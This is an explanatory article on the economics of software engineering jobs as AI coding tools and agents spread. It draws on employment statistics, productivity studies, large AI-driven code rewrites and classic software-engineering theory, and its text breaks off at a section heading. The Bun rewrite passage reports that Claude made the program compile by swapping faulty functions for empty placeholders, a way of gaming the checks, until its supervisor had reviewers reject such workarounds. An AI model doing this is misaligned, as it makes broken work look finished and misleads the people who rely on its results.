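# Will software engineering remain a protected occupation as AI automates programming?

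## What would it mean for software engineering to be a protected occupation?

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. It grew from the small programming teams of the 1940s and 1950s into a large and well-paid occupation. The median software developer in the United States earned $135,980 in May 2025, more than two and a half times the median for all workers. For most of its history, the occupation also seemed safe from automation because people were needed to program the machines.

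AI systems can now write programs. Coding assistants suggest or explain code while a person works, and coding agents carry out a programming task over many steps, with or without a person watching. Whether software engineering remains a protected occupation depends on what engineers do besides writing code and on what "protected" means.

### From a requirement to a working system

Suppose a bank wants to let customers freeze a lost card from their phones. An engineer first has to establish the requirements, such as whether a frozen card still pays for subscriptions, who may unfreeze it, and how the bank verifies that a caller is the customer. The next step is to design how the phone app, the card-processing system and the fraud department's records register the freeze, in an order that gives a thief no chance to use the card. Writing, testing and releasing the code come only after that. The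 program then needs maintenance for as long as it is in use, because phone makers change their operating systems, regulators change the rules and users find faults.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes much the same sequence in its careers handbook. According to the August 2026 entry, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers analyse what users need, design each piece of a system, plan how the pieces will work together, keep the program running and document it for whoever changes it later. BLS says that "writing code is not their primary responsibility".

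Each of these steps is a task, and a job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. When AI takes over a task, the job may survive, with the worker spending those hours on the remaining tasks. AI may also take over so much of the job that the employer needs fewer people, or nobody. Much of the disagreement about software engineers is over which of these will happen, and knowing that AI writes good code is not enough to predict which.

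### Developers and programmers

BLS does not count software engineers separately. It includes them among software developers, a separate category from computer programmers. Programmers mainly turn the designs of developers and engineers into "instructions that a computer can follow", according to the handbook entry *Computer Programmers* (August 2025). Developers have a wider job, which starts with the customer.

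Software developers outnumber computer programmers by about eighteen to one. In its annual survey of employers, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), BLS estimated that 1,687,890 people worked as developers and 92,230 as programmers in May 2025. Testers, web developers and interface designers have their own categories, and including them brings the total to about 2.15 million. The survey excludes the self-employed. The handbook includes them and gives somewhat higher figures of 1,717,800 developers in 2025 and 121,200 programmers in 2024. Because BLS builds each survey estimate from six rounds of responses spread over three years, a sudden shift in the kinds of staff that firms employ takes time to show in full.

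The blurred boundary between programmers and developers makes it harder to judge AI's effect from these figures. BLS says that their duties overlap in some businesses, and it expects some of the more skilled programming tasks to move to developers. A fall in the number of programmers can mean that programming work has disappeared, or that people with a different job title now do it.

The fall also began long before AI could write code. The United States had more than 300,000 programming jobs in 1980 and over 700,000 at the height of the dot-com boom, Fortune (2025) reported, and the number has since dropped by about half. (That series runs far above the BLS employer survey, so its direction is a better guide than its level.)

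### Two kinds of protection

An occupation has legal protection when the law reserves its work for certain people. Licensing does this directly for doctors. A liability rule can do it indirectly by making a named person legally responsible for the result, so that an employer needs someone to sign off on the work. Software engineers in the United States have very little legal protection. BLS describes certificates in particular programming languages or vendors' products, which some companies require of their programmers, but it mentions no licence. Employers usually expect a bachelor's degree, but by custom rather than law.

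Economic protection depends on how people in the occupation fare, whatever the law says. The four outcomes that show this are employment, hiring, pay and entry. Employment is the number of people who hold the jobs, and hiring is the flow of people into them. Economists often track hiring through job postings, which measure how many workers employers seek, not how many they employ. Entry is whether a new graduate with no experience can find a first job.

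Employment or average pay can look healthy while graduates struggle to find work. BLS expects the number of developers and testers to grow by 185,400 between 2025 and 2035, or roughly 18,500 a year, but it expects about 106,100 openings a year. More than four in five of those openings come from people retiring or moving to other work. If employers stopped filling those places, newcomers would struggle to get in well before employers dismissed any existing staff. Average pay might even rise, since the people who remained would be the experienced ones.

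An occupation can have legal protection without economic protection, or the reverse. Licensing limits who may do the work but does not create demand for it. Software engineers prospered for decades without licences, so their jobs have depended almost entirely on employers' demand for their work.

### Why the occupation looked safe

Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) is the best-known attempt to work out which jobs computers could take. Until then, economists had mostly assumed that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and help people with the rest. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data, would extend automation to non-routine work. They expected three obstacles to hold it back for a decade or two: handling irregular objects in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence,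 and social intelligence such as negotiation or care.

To quantify this, they worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine ratings of each occupation, including originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The ratings came from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation requires. For each of 702 occupations, they used the model to estimate the probability that computers could do the whole job.

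Official statistics at the time split software developers into two groups. Frey and Osborne put the risk of automation at 0.042 for developers of applications, close to the 0.035 for lawyers, and at 0.13 for developers of systems software. Computer programmers scored 0.48. Frey and Osborne called anything under 0.3 low risk and anything over 0.7 high risk, so both kinds of developer were low risk and programmers were in the middle. They attributed the low scores of engineers and scientists to the creative intelligence that such work demands. They argued that a machine can easily produce something new, but that it is hard to state what people would find valuable clearly enough to put it into a program. They expected computers to make people in these fields more productive, though they allowed that full replacement was possible in the long run.

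The scores have more decimal places than the method can justify. None of the three software occupations was among the 70 that Frey and Osborne labelled, so the model extrapolated their scores from other jobs. They tested the model by checking that it could reproduce their own labels, which is no evidence that the labels would come true. The probabilities also refer to the automation of a complete occupation, so a job would still count as not automated if a computer did most of the tasks and a person did the rest.

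The paper's text is also less reassuring than its table. "Even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable," Frey and Osborne wrote, and they foresaw algorithms that would learn from large databases of code to write programs to a person's specification. They had argued that a task is easy to automate when there is plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Code meets both conditions rather well, because programmers have published vast amounts of it and a program either passes its tests or fails them.

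Official forecasters also distinguished between the two categories. Fortune reported that BLS projected 17 per cent more software developers and about 10 per cent fewer programmers in 2033 than in 2023.

### What AI exposure measures

Researchers now usually ask a narrower question than Frey and Osborne did. They measure AI exposure, which is how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is used for. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, considers workers more exposed when AI can perform more of their occupation's tasks (EIG, 2025). The definition does not include job losses.

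In August 2026 BLS published its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines five earlier measures. Three are theoretical. For two of these, researchers asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding tools, could cut the time a task takes by at least half. For the third, they asked survey respondents whether particular AI applications relate to the abilities a job needs. The other two measures are based on observed use. Anthropic and Microsoft each matched what people did with their AI products, Claude and Copilot, to lists of occupational tasks or activities.

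BLS ranked every occupation on each measure, took the median rank among the theoretical measures and the median among the observed ones, and sorted the occupations into low, moderate, high and very high bands.

Current measures rank programmers and developers among the occupations most exposed to AI, because much of what they produce is text. Singulariki, a third-party website that compiles published scores and is only a rough guide, places programmers at the 97th percentile for the overlap between their tasks and AI. TechInformed, a trade publication, counted 206 occupations in the top band of the BLS classification, about a quarter of the total, including web developers. High exposure does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. According to the same report, BLS expects employment over the decade to 2035 to grow by nearly 4 per cent among web developers and fall by 5 per cent among customer service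 representatives, who are also in the top band.

BLS warns against reading the bands as forecasts of employment, pay or the replacement of workers. Some of its other cautions matter particularly for software. The theoretical measures assume AI as it stood no later than mid-2023, before coding agents could do much. The observed measures show which tasks people bring to AI but not who those people are, so a shopkeeper who has Claude write a small program for the till adds to the programmers' score. All five measures also treat a job as a set of separate items, so they leave out the connections between tasks that the two sides disagree about. One slow step can hold up everything else, and doing one task faster can make another more valuable.

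### Substitutes, complements and elasticities

AI substitutes for people when it does their work, and complements them when it makes their work more valuable. One tool can do both. Frey and Osborne gave the example of legal research software, which was replacing paralegals while helping the lawyers who used the results. In a software firm, the same coding agent might replace the person who writes code to a specification and make the specification writer's work more valuable.

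The elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If software became one per cent cheaper and customers bought two per cent more of it, the elasticity would be two, and they would spend more on software than before. If they bought only half a per cent more, they would spend less. Cheaper code should make software cheaper, so the number of engineers that firms want depends heavily on how much more software customers buy when the price falls.

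The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as AI, can replace another, such as human effort. When it is near zero, one can hardly replace the other at all. For example, if every program needed a fixed amount of an engineer's judgement, a firm that rented more coding agents would finish no more programs until it hired another engineer. When the elasticity is high, the firm can respond to cheaper AI by buying more of it and paying for fewer hours of human work.

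### The two arguments

People who expect engineers to stay necessary usually argue that writing code has always been easier than deciding what a system should do, fitting it to the other systems it touches, and understanding it well enough to change it years later without breaking it. As code gets cheaper, they say, firms build and connect more of it, so the difficult part of the work grows. On this view, AI complements engineers and makes them more valuable because there is more complexity to manage.

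The substitution argument is that firms pay engineers to get working software, so if AI can deliver it for less, they will buy the AI. One engineer directing several agents can do what a team used to do, and a firm that already has most of the software it wants will not keep the team. On this view, the rest of the job is not protected either, because AI is also getting better at working out requirements, designing, testing and maintaining software, and no licence requires firms to leave that work to people.

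## How much programming can AI do, and how much more software results?

Both sides of the debate accept that AI can write code. They disagree about how much finished software results and how much of the work of turning code into a finished product still needs a person. Each generation of coding tools since 2022 has taken over more of that work, so the disagreement is now partly testable.

### What each generation of tools leaves to people

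*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of AI coding tools. The first, autocomplete, dates from June 2022, when GitHub, the main platform for storing and sharing code, launched Copilot, an assistant that suggested the next lines as a developer typed. The developer accepted or rejected each suggestion and did the rest of the job as before.

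Interactive coding agents came into use in early 2025. A developer describes a task, and an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches, approves the changes and is responsible for how they fit the rest of the program.

Autonomous agents followed within months. From May 2025 a developer could assign a task to GitHub's agent as she would to a colleague. The agent works alone on a remote computer and submits a pull request, a proposed change for someone to review. The person still chooses and describes the task, reads the result, and either asks for revisions or merges the change into the main version of the program. People also decide when to publish a new version for users. The two kinds of agent are now harder to tell apart, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending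 on the size of the task and how closely the developer watches.

### Two large rewrites

People download Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, more than 22 million times a month. Memory errors made it leak memory or crash. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many such errors.

In May 2026, Claude rewrote Bun, a JavaScript runtime, in Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the AI bill at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Three median US developers earn about $408,000 in a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source, but the new version is in wide use. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, found the names of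 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

Claude wrote the code, while Sumner planned and supervised the work. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old language should look in the new one, and Claude saved the results as a guide. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two other copies checked each piece of code and were told to find reasons it was wrong. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the copies kept undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, Claude made the program compile by replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders, so he had the reviewing copies reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging,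 he checked that the tests were really running. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

The rewrite suited AI unusually well. The old program fully specified what the new one had to do, and the agents could check their work at every step against a test suite with about a million checks. Nobody had to find out what users wanted, as the bank's engineer did before letting customers freeze their cards. If software work divides into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it, the rewrite was nearly all execution.

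GitHub did a similar job when it rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agent in Rust. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reports that coding agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. GitHub credited one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović calls that true in a narrow sense, because Stephen Toub drove the project while teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other software. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout and added the new code through 128 pull requests with human review. The pull requests averaged over 6,000 lines each, and Jovanović notes that no person read all the code. Human review on this scale means checking tests, samples of the code and the agents' methods.

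These projects may not have replaced any engineers. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Sumner says that the realistic alternative was to do nothing and go on fixing the bugs. Rewriting a working program used to have a bad reputation, and in 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called it "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, quotes that warning and then lists rewrites by Shopify, X and Discord alongside those of Bun and GitHub. Firms began to want some of this work only once it became cheap, but a firm that would have paid for a rewrite anyway now needs far fewer people to do it.

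### Everyday tasks

Few tasks come with a million ready-made checks, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) covers a wider range of work inside OpenAI. In October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

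The success rate has doubled in seven months, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But with a success rate of 46 per cent, someone still has to work out which attempts failed and finish the job. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than four times the median US developer's pay, so AI used this heavily costs more than many of the people it might replace.

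In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI saved good programmers any time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

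The trial is now out of date because it tested tools from before most of the agents described here. METR ran a follow-up from August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took about 4 per cent less time, again with a margin that included no gain. METR thought that these figures probably understated the benefit. Many developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, or had held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, so the tasks on which AI helped most were missing. The first trial still shows that developers are poor judges of their own speed, which is a good reason to look at records of what they produce.

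### From lines of code to releases

GitHub keeps records of developers' work. Developers write lines of code in files and save their changes in bundles called commits. They submit one or more commits as a pull request. Each project has its own store of code, and its developers occasionally publish a release, a numbered version packaged for users. Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 people to measure what happened at each of these steps when a developer started using an AI tool.

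Demirer and colleagues dated each developer's first use of AI from Microsoft's records of Copilot and from traces in public projects, such as a settings file that Claude Code reads when it starts. They then matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because by 2025 many developers with no visible trace of AI were probably using it in private, and a comparison with them would have hidden part of the effect. For each adopter, they measured the change in weekly output between the 11 weeks before adoption and weeks 21 to 30 after it, then subtracted the change in the matched developer's output.

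The table gives the percentage increases that Demirer and colleagues found.

| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | about 1,630 |
| Files | 51 | 187 | 52 | about 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | about 180 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | about 150 |
| Projects | 14 | 26 | 14 | about 50 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured | about 30 |

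Press accounts often confuse these figures. The much-quoted 180 per cent rise in commits is for a developer who uses all three generations of tools, and adds together the effect of each. Interactive agents alone added 109 per cent, and autonomous agents 34 per cent.

In their summary, Demirer and colleagues compare a 180 per cent rise in commits with a 30 per cent rise in releases, as does Eastwood's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The 180 per cent includes autonomous agents, but the 30 per cent covers only autocomplete and interactive agents, because autonomous agents cannot publish releases themselves. Autocomplete and interactive agents alone raised commits by about 145 per cent, which is still far more than the rise in releases.

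The release figure is also the least certain. Most developers publish no releases in a typical few months, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave them out. Claude Code's users published 29 per cent more releases, while users of GitHub's interactive agent and of Codex published hardly any more than before. This gap may reflect differences between the products or between their users. Demirer and colleagues suspect that Claude Code attracts more expert programmers because it works through a text-based command line.

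People often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could make any tool look productive. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits showed a lasting rise of about 23 per cent after people adopted Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any computer, though some of that rise may be a real benefit. Earlier field experiments found a gain of about 26 per cent from autocomplete, so the 36 per cent in the table may be somewhat high. A bias of this size could not account for the 109 per cent gain from interactive agents.

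The table's percentages are averages over individual developers, and the least active developers gained most. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 per cent in the least active quarter and by 62 per cent in the most active. If one developer goes from two commits a week to four and another goes from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined commits rise by only 13 per cent. Total output therefore grew by less than the table suggests.

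Newer models would raise the figures. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect held steady through mid-2025 and climbed steeply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. The measurements stop at the end of 2025, before the release of the models that rewrote Bun.

### Do people use the extra software?

Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces up to the spring of 2026. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New apps on Google Play had been declining for years, but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no change.

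Use of new apps did not rise as more were released. Demirer and colleagues found that the total ratings or downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

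Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor because their makers skipped the testing and polishing that take human time, or whether they are as good as the old ones but users have no more attention to give. The first explanation would mean that software still needs engineers' work after the code exists. The second would mean that the market for new apps is near its limit, which would make cheaper software less likely to create jobs.

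However, the app store data leave out software that firms build for themselves or sell to other firms. If the bank from the earlier example added its card-freezing feature to an app it already had, the feature would not appear in these counts either.

### The weak-link calculation

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a weak link, meaning that the slowest necessary step limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. In their model, each step combines the output of the previous step with work done at that step. Reviewers, for instance, combine finished code with their own time. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which is low, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of review time.

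A simplified version with a single step shows what such a number implies. Let A be AI-assisted coding and H human effort on everything else, and let both start at 1:

Output = (0.5 A⁻³ + 0.5 H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. At the start, output is 1. If A rises to 8 and H stays the same, the coding term shrinks to 0.5/512, or about 0.001, and the human term stays at 0.5. Output is then 0.501 to the power of −1/3, which is 1.26. Eight times as much coding therefore produces about 26 per cent more software.

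Raising A alone cannot lift output above 1.26. If coding were unlimited, its term would vanish and output would be 0.5 to the power of −1/3, which is 1.26. Most of the gain comes early, since doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. By contrast, with A at 8, doubling H takes output from 1.26 to 2.51. This illustrates the complement argument that an extra hour of human work adds more when there is more code.

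The equal weights of 0.5 are only illustrative, and the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same weights, unlimited coding would double output at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it by eight at 0.75. Demirer and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.75 for the code coming into a step and 0.25 for effort at that step, which raises the ceiling for one step to 59 per cent. But their model has five steps between lines of code and a release, and the gain shrinks at each one. After all five, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent they observed for autocomplete.

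Demirer and colleagues derived the 0.25 estimate from autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code and so gives the cleanest test. The estimate therefore describes only how software teams worked with the tools of 2022. The model also holds human effort fixed at every later step, whereas a team that spends less time writing code can spend more on reviewing it. They call the model highly stylised and do not present it as the true production function.

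They also found that the model underpredicts the effect of interactive agents, falling short by about two-thirds for files, commits and pull requests. Agents evidently help with the steps above writing lines of code, and autonomous agents produce whole pull requests. The ceiling in the equation holds only while H is human, and every step that agents learn to do well moves work from H to A. The low elasticity therefore supports the view that engineers complement AI, but the agents' larger-than-predicted effects support the view that this complementary work will shrink.

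### A firm that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

The doubling is consistent with the GitHub data, in which developers using all three generations of tools opened about 150 per cent more pull requests. But the doubling is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the weak-link model. With the fitted numbers, a tool that only wrote lines of code could raise pull requests by at most about 20 per cent, however fast it wrote them. Either agents did much of the preparation of the pull requests, or reviewers got through more of them, or both.

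The steady revert rate also counts against the idea that AI floods a firm with bad code. But a firm reverts changes that break something, and it may keep code that works for years even if it is hard to maintain. The order to double output also complicates the result, because developers can meet a target for pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. In the GitHub figures, the gain was still high at the pull request stage, but most of what remained disappeared before release.

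### The share of code that AI writes

Software firms often announce what share of their code AI writes. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5 per cent of public commits on GitHub by early 2026, and that was an undercount, since developers often submit AI's work under their own names. Such shares show how widely people use the tools, but they are weak evidence about jobs.

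Suppose a developer uses all three generations of tools and her lines of code rise to 17.3 times their old number, the average in the GitHub data. If she still writes as many lines herself as she used to, AI now accounts for 94 per cent of her code, and her releases are up by about 30 per cent. Another developer could reach the same 94 per cent by handing over nearly all the code he used to write and producing no more software than before, in which case his employer might need fewer people. The share is the same in both cases because it counts lines of code, which are what AI produces most easily. Agents also tend to write longer code than people do for the same purpose.

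The rise in finished software per developer is a better guide, and even a modest rise matters. If each developer can publish 30 per cent more releases, a firm that wants only as many releases as before needs fewer than eight developers for every ten it had. Demirer told Eastwood that smaller teams were an obvious first step. After that, he said, a firm could retrain or hire people to merge, release and maintain software, or it could keep all its developers and run more teams on more projects.

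## Does the growing complexity of software protect engineers?

A firm that keeps all its developers as AI automates programming needs more work for them. The argument that software's growing complexity will create that work is about forty years old. The people who first made it were thinking of programming languages and management methods, and only part of what they wrote applies to AI.

### What better tools cannot remove

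The computer scientist Frederick Brooks divided the difficulty of building software into two parts in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow machine, and better tools can remove it. Essential complexity comes from the problem the software has to solve. When a bank lets customers freeze a card, somebody has to decide whether the card still pays for subscriptions, and that decision is equally hard in any programming language.

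Brooks gave several reasons why the essential part is so large. Engineers merge similar parts of a program, so a bigger program has more distinct parts, and the number of ways they can affect one another grows faster than the number of parts. A program also has to fit systems and rules that other people designed, often arbitrarily. The bank cannot simplify the card networks' message formats or its regulator's rules by redesigning its own software. Successful programs also keep changing, because people find new uses for them and keep using them after the original machines wear out.

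Brooks calculated that if a share *a* of the work is accidental, a tool that eliminates it multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. He believed that earlier inventions had already removed much of the accidental difficulty, so he predicted that no single development in the next ten years would bring a tenfold improvement.

Brooks rejected AI as one of the candidates because he thought the hard part was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". Some of his reasoning no longer holds. He doubted that a computer could write programs from a statement of the problem, since in most cases a person would have to specify the method of solution too. Coding agents now choose the method themselves. He also counted specifying, designing and testing a program as essential, and agents now do a good deal of the design and testing. The distinction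 between accidental and essential complexity therefore no longer separates what AI can do from what it cannot.

Brooks's point about requirements has held up better. He wrote that clients do not know exactly what they want and cannot specify it correctly until they have tried some versions. His remedy was to build rough prototypes quickly and let the client react. AI makes prototypes very quick to build, so it speeds up the essential part as well, though a client still has to try them and choose.

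### Software that is never finished

Choices about a program continue after it goes into use. Colyer (2020), in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, summarises a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over the years. Lehman distinguished programs that someone can fully specify in advance from programs that become part of the activity they serve. The rewrite of Bun was close to the first kind, but the bank's card system is the second. Once customers can freeze a card in seconds, they will do it whenever they misplace one, and the bank will then need a quick way to unfreeze it.

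Lehman held that programs like the bank's must keep changing just to stay useful. According to his law of increasing complexity, each round of changes also increases the program's complexity "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it" (quoted in Mens, 2016, *Research trends in structural software complexity*).

The evidence for the law is mixed. Mens describes a study in which structural complexity, a measure of how tangled a program's parts are, rose in 38 of 108 fairly small open-source projects, stayed level in 53 and fell in 17. Eleven of the 17 grew as they became less tangled. The Mozilla web browser also became less tangled after a redesign and stayed that way as it grew. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), several studies have found that Lehman's laws hold for most open-source projects but not all. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency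 Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) reports partial support among collections of code packages that depend on one another, if the number of links per package is a fair measure of complexity.

Complexity therefore creates work, but it does not follow that people will do it. Agents can tidy code as well as add to it.

One of Lehman's less famous laws may protect engineers better. He found that each release can change a program only about as much as the people working on it can absorb. In one operating system he studied, releases that changed the code faster than usual caused extreme trouble, and the team needed another release to clean up. A team whose agents change ten times as much code would soon reach that limit, unless the agents could keep track of the program too. In *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997) suggested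 that software development is hard to improve because it involves feedback at many levels. That would help explain why writing much more code has led to few extra releases.

### Knowledge that is not in the code

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the theory of the program that its makers hold in their heads. Someone who has this theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, which tells them where to make the change.

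In one of his cases, a group wanted to extend another group's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The second group had the full code, its documentation and much written discussion of the design, but in several major cases they proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that used the compiler's existing structure. Other people later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

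Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. The death becomes visible when someone requests a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought it strictly impossible to recover the theory from the documents alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch. If he was right, the engineers who understand a working system are very hard to replace.

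Naur believed that the theory of a program could exist only in people, because nobody can write down rules for recognising that two situations are alike. Large language models learn from examples and do not need such rules, so his reasoning does not exclude them. But they lack anything that the original team never wrote down, such as why a bank's fraud department once insisted on a delay before a card unfreezes. Claude's rewrite of Bun does not refute Naur, because Bun's creator directed it. A better test would be an abandoned program that nobody remembers.

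### Deciding, executing and delivering

The fullest recent version of the complexity argument is *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there. They describe software development as a sandwich. The top layer is deciding (framing the problem, specifying the solution and planning), the middle layer is executing (design and writing code), and the bottom layer is delivering (testing, integration and maintenance). Engineers move back and forth between the layers during a project.

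Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has squeezed the middle layer and left the other two largely intact. They identified three bottlenecks from what engineers write about their own work. People have to decide and specify what to build, verify the result and be accountable for it, and understand the code, the business and its surroundings deeply enough to do either.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more of the decisions over time, but they expect people to move on to harder ones. Suppose the bank's agents can settle how to store a card freeze and how to word the error message. Other banks' agents can do the same, so those decisions give the bank no advantage. Its staff turn to harder questions, such as whether a customer should be able to block a card at only one shop. Since software grows more complex over time, Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process.

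They argue that AI is still too unreliable for a team to release critical software that nobody has fully tested and understood. They expect the engineer's job to become like a crane operator's, with the machine doing the heavy lifting and a person controlling it.

Business executives make similar arguments. Alexis Le Quoc, chief technology officer of Datadog, says people remain essential for managing complexity, security and the work of whole teams (Business Standard, *Coding agents won't replace software engineers*, 2026). Datadog has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells tools for monitoring complex software.

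Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish agentic engineering, in which an engineer supervises an agent and takes responsibility for the result, from vibe coding, in which a person tells the agent what to do and does not review the code. They cite SWE-chat, a dataset of conversations that open-source developers agreed to record with coding agents. In that dataset, only 44 per cent of the code that agents produced survived into the developers' commits. Vibe-coded commits introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of commits that people wrote alone.

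The developers in SWE-chat volunteered, and those who vibe-code may differ from the others in skill and type of project, so vibe-coding may not be the only cause of the ninefold gap. The 44 per cent figure could mean that agents write a lot of bad code, or that code now takes so little effort to produce that developers ask for several versions and keep one.

The most common request in SWE-chat was for help understanding existing code (19 per cent), ahead of writing new code (13 per cent). This supports the view that understanding is a bottleneck, but it also shows engineers using AI to get past it. If an agent can help a newcomer understand an unfamiliar program in days, the person who has known it for ten years loses some of the protection that Naur described.

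### Where the working day goes

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that writing code was never the bottleneck, and they support this with a 2019 study of developers' time. In the earlier research it reviewed, the share of time developers spent coding ranged from 9 to 61 per cent, and the study's own data from about 6,000 developers at Microsoft were consistent with that. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, reports that on a typical day the Microsoft developers spent 15 per cent of their time writing or reading code, 14 per cent debugging, 8 per cent running tests, 2 per cent on documentation, 15 per cent in meetings and 10 per cent on email. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, cites a survey by the software company Tidelift and the news site The New Stack, in which engineers spent 32 per cent of their time writing or improving code.

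Brooks's formula turns these shares into gains in output. The table shows the gains if AI removes all the work in each row, everything else takes as long as before, and engineers spend the time they save on more projects of the same kind.

| Work that AI removes | Share of time (%) | Output per engineer | Engineers needed for the same output, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, lowest estimate | 9 | 1.10 times | 91 |
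| Coding at Microsoft | 15 | 1.18 times | 85 |
| Writing or improving code, Tidelift survey | 32 | 1.47 times | 68 |
| Coding, debugging, testing and documentation at Microsoft | 39 | 1.64 times | 61 |
| Coding, highest estimate | 61 | 2.56 times | 39 |
| Brooks's threshold | 90 | 10 times | 10 |

Automating any of the measured shares of work would fall far short of a tenfold gain in productivity, as Brooks would have expected. But much smaller gains can still eliminate jobs. If AI removed 39 per cent of the work, a firm that wanted no more software than before would need only 61 engineers for every 100 it had. So AI can threaten many jobs even if coding takes up a small part of the day.

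Some of the remaining time also depends on team size. Ten people form 45 pairs and five people form only ten, so a smaller team needs fewer meetings and emails. But the Microsoft survey predates coding agents, and supervising agents is demanding. Willison writes that it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m., and Narayanan and Kapoor report a similar experience.

### Can AI also decide and check?

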